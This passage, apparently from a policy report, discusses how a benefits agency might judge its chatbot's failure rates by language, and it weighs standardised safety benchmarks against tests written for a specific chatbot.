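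The agency can give a clear answer without hiding the uncertainty by comparing each range with its 1% limit. The whole Polish range is above 1%, so the chatbot fails in Polish. The English range runs from just below 1% to 5%, so the chatbot probably fails in English too, but the test was too small to be sure. If the failure rate stayed at 2% over 1,000 English messages, the range would narrow to about 1.3% to 3.1%, and the chatbot would clearly fail. But the agency already plans to fix the chatbot in both languages, so it should save its money for the retest instead of paying for a larger test now.

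One striking case can also mislead policymakers. A practitioner in the Data & Society study warned that "you cannot make a policy on one example" and described a separate stage in which colleagues look for similar cases and measure the problem. That stage is right for a rule that will apply to a whole industry, but the agency can switch off one kind of answer sooner, because doing so has little downside and is easy to reverse.

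### Standard tests against tests that fit

Officials can compare results if they use the same test for every product. In April 2024 the industry group MLCommons released a trial version of a safety benchmark with more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm, including hate, violent crime and self-harm. Each model received an overall score and a score for each category. By contrast, Ofcom points out that red-teaming results are hard to compare even within one organisation.

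The benefits chatbot could score very well on such a benchmark and still give Polish speakers the wrong deadline. A test written for the chatbot would be more likely to find the fault, but wouldn't show whether another agency's chatbot was better. Some developers also told Ofcom they feared a rigid standard would lock in one method while the field was still new.

Standard tests work best for risks where people agree on what counts as a failure. Feffer and colleagues distinguish these risks from ones where people disagree about the definition or the danger. A wrong deadline is an error for every claimant, but whether the chatbot's tone is condescending depends on the reader. A shared scoring rule for tone could therefore force testers to ignore a real difference between groups of claimants.

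Agencies can get some of both benefits by standardising the prompt family and scoring but leaving the wording to each tester. Every benefits agency could test what happens when a claimant suggests a deadline that is too late, using its own deadlines and the languages its claimants speak. They would all send the same number of messages, have people check the judge in the same way and report each language separately. The results would be less comparable than those of a fixed benchmark, since some agencies might write easier messages than others. Agencies could reduce this by exchanging samples of their messages and running them on each other's chatbots.
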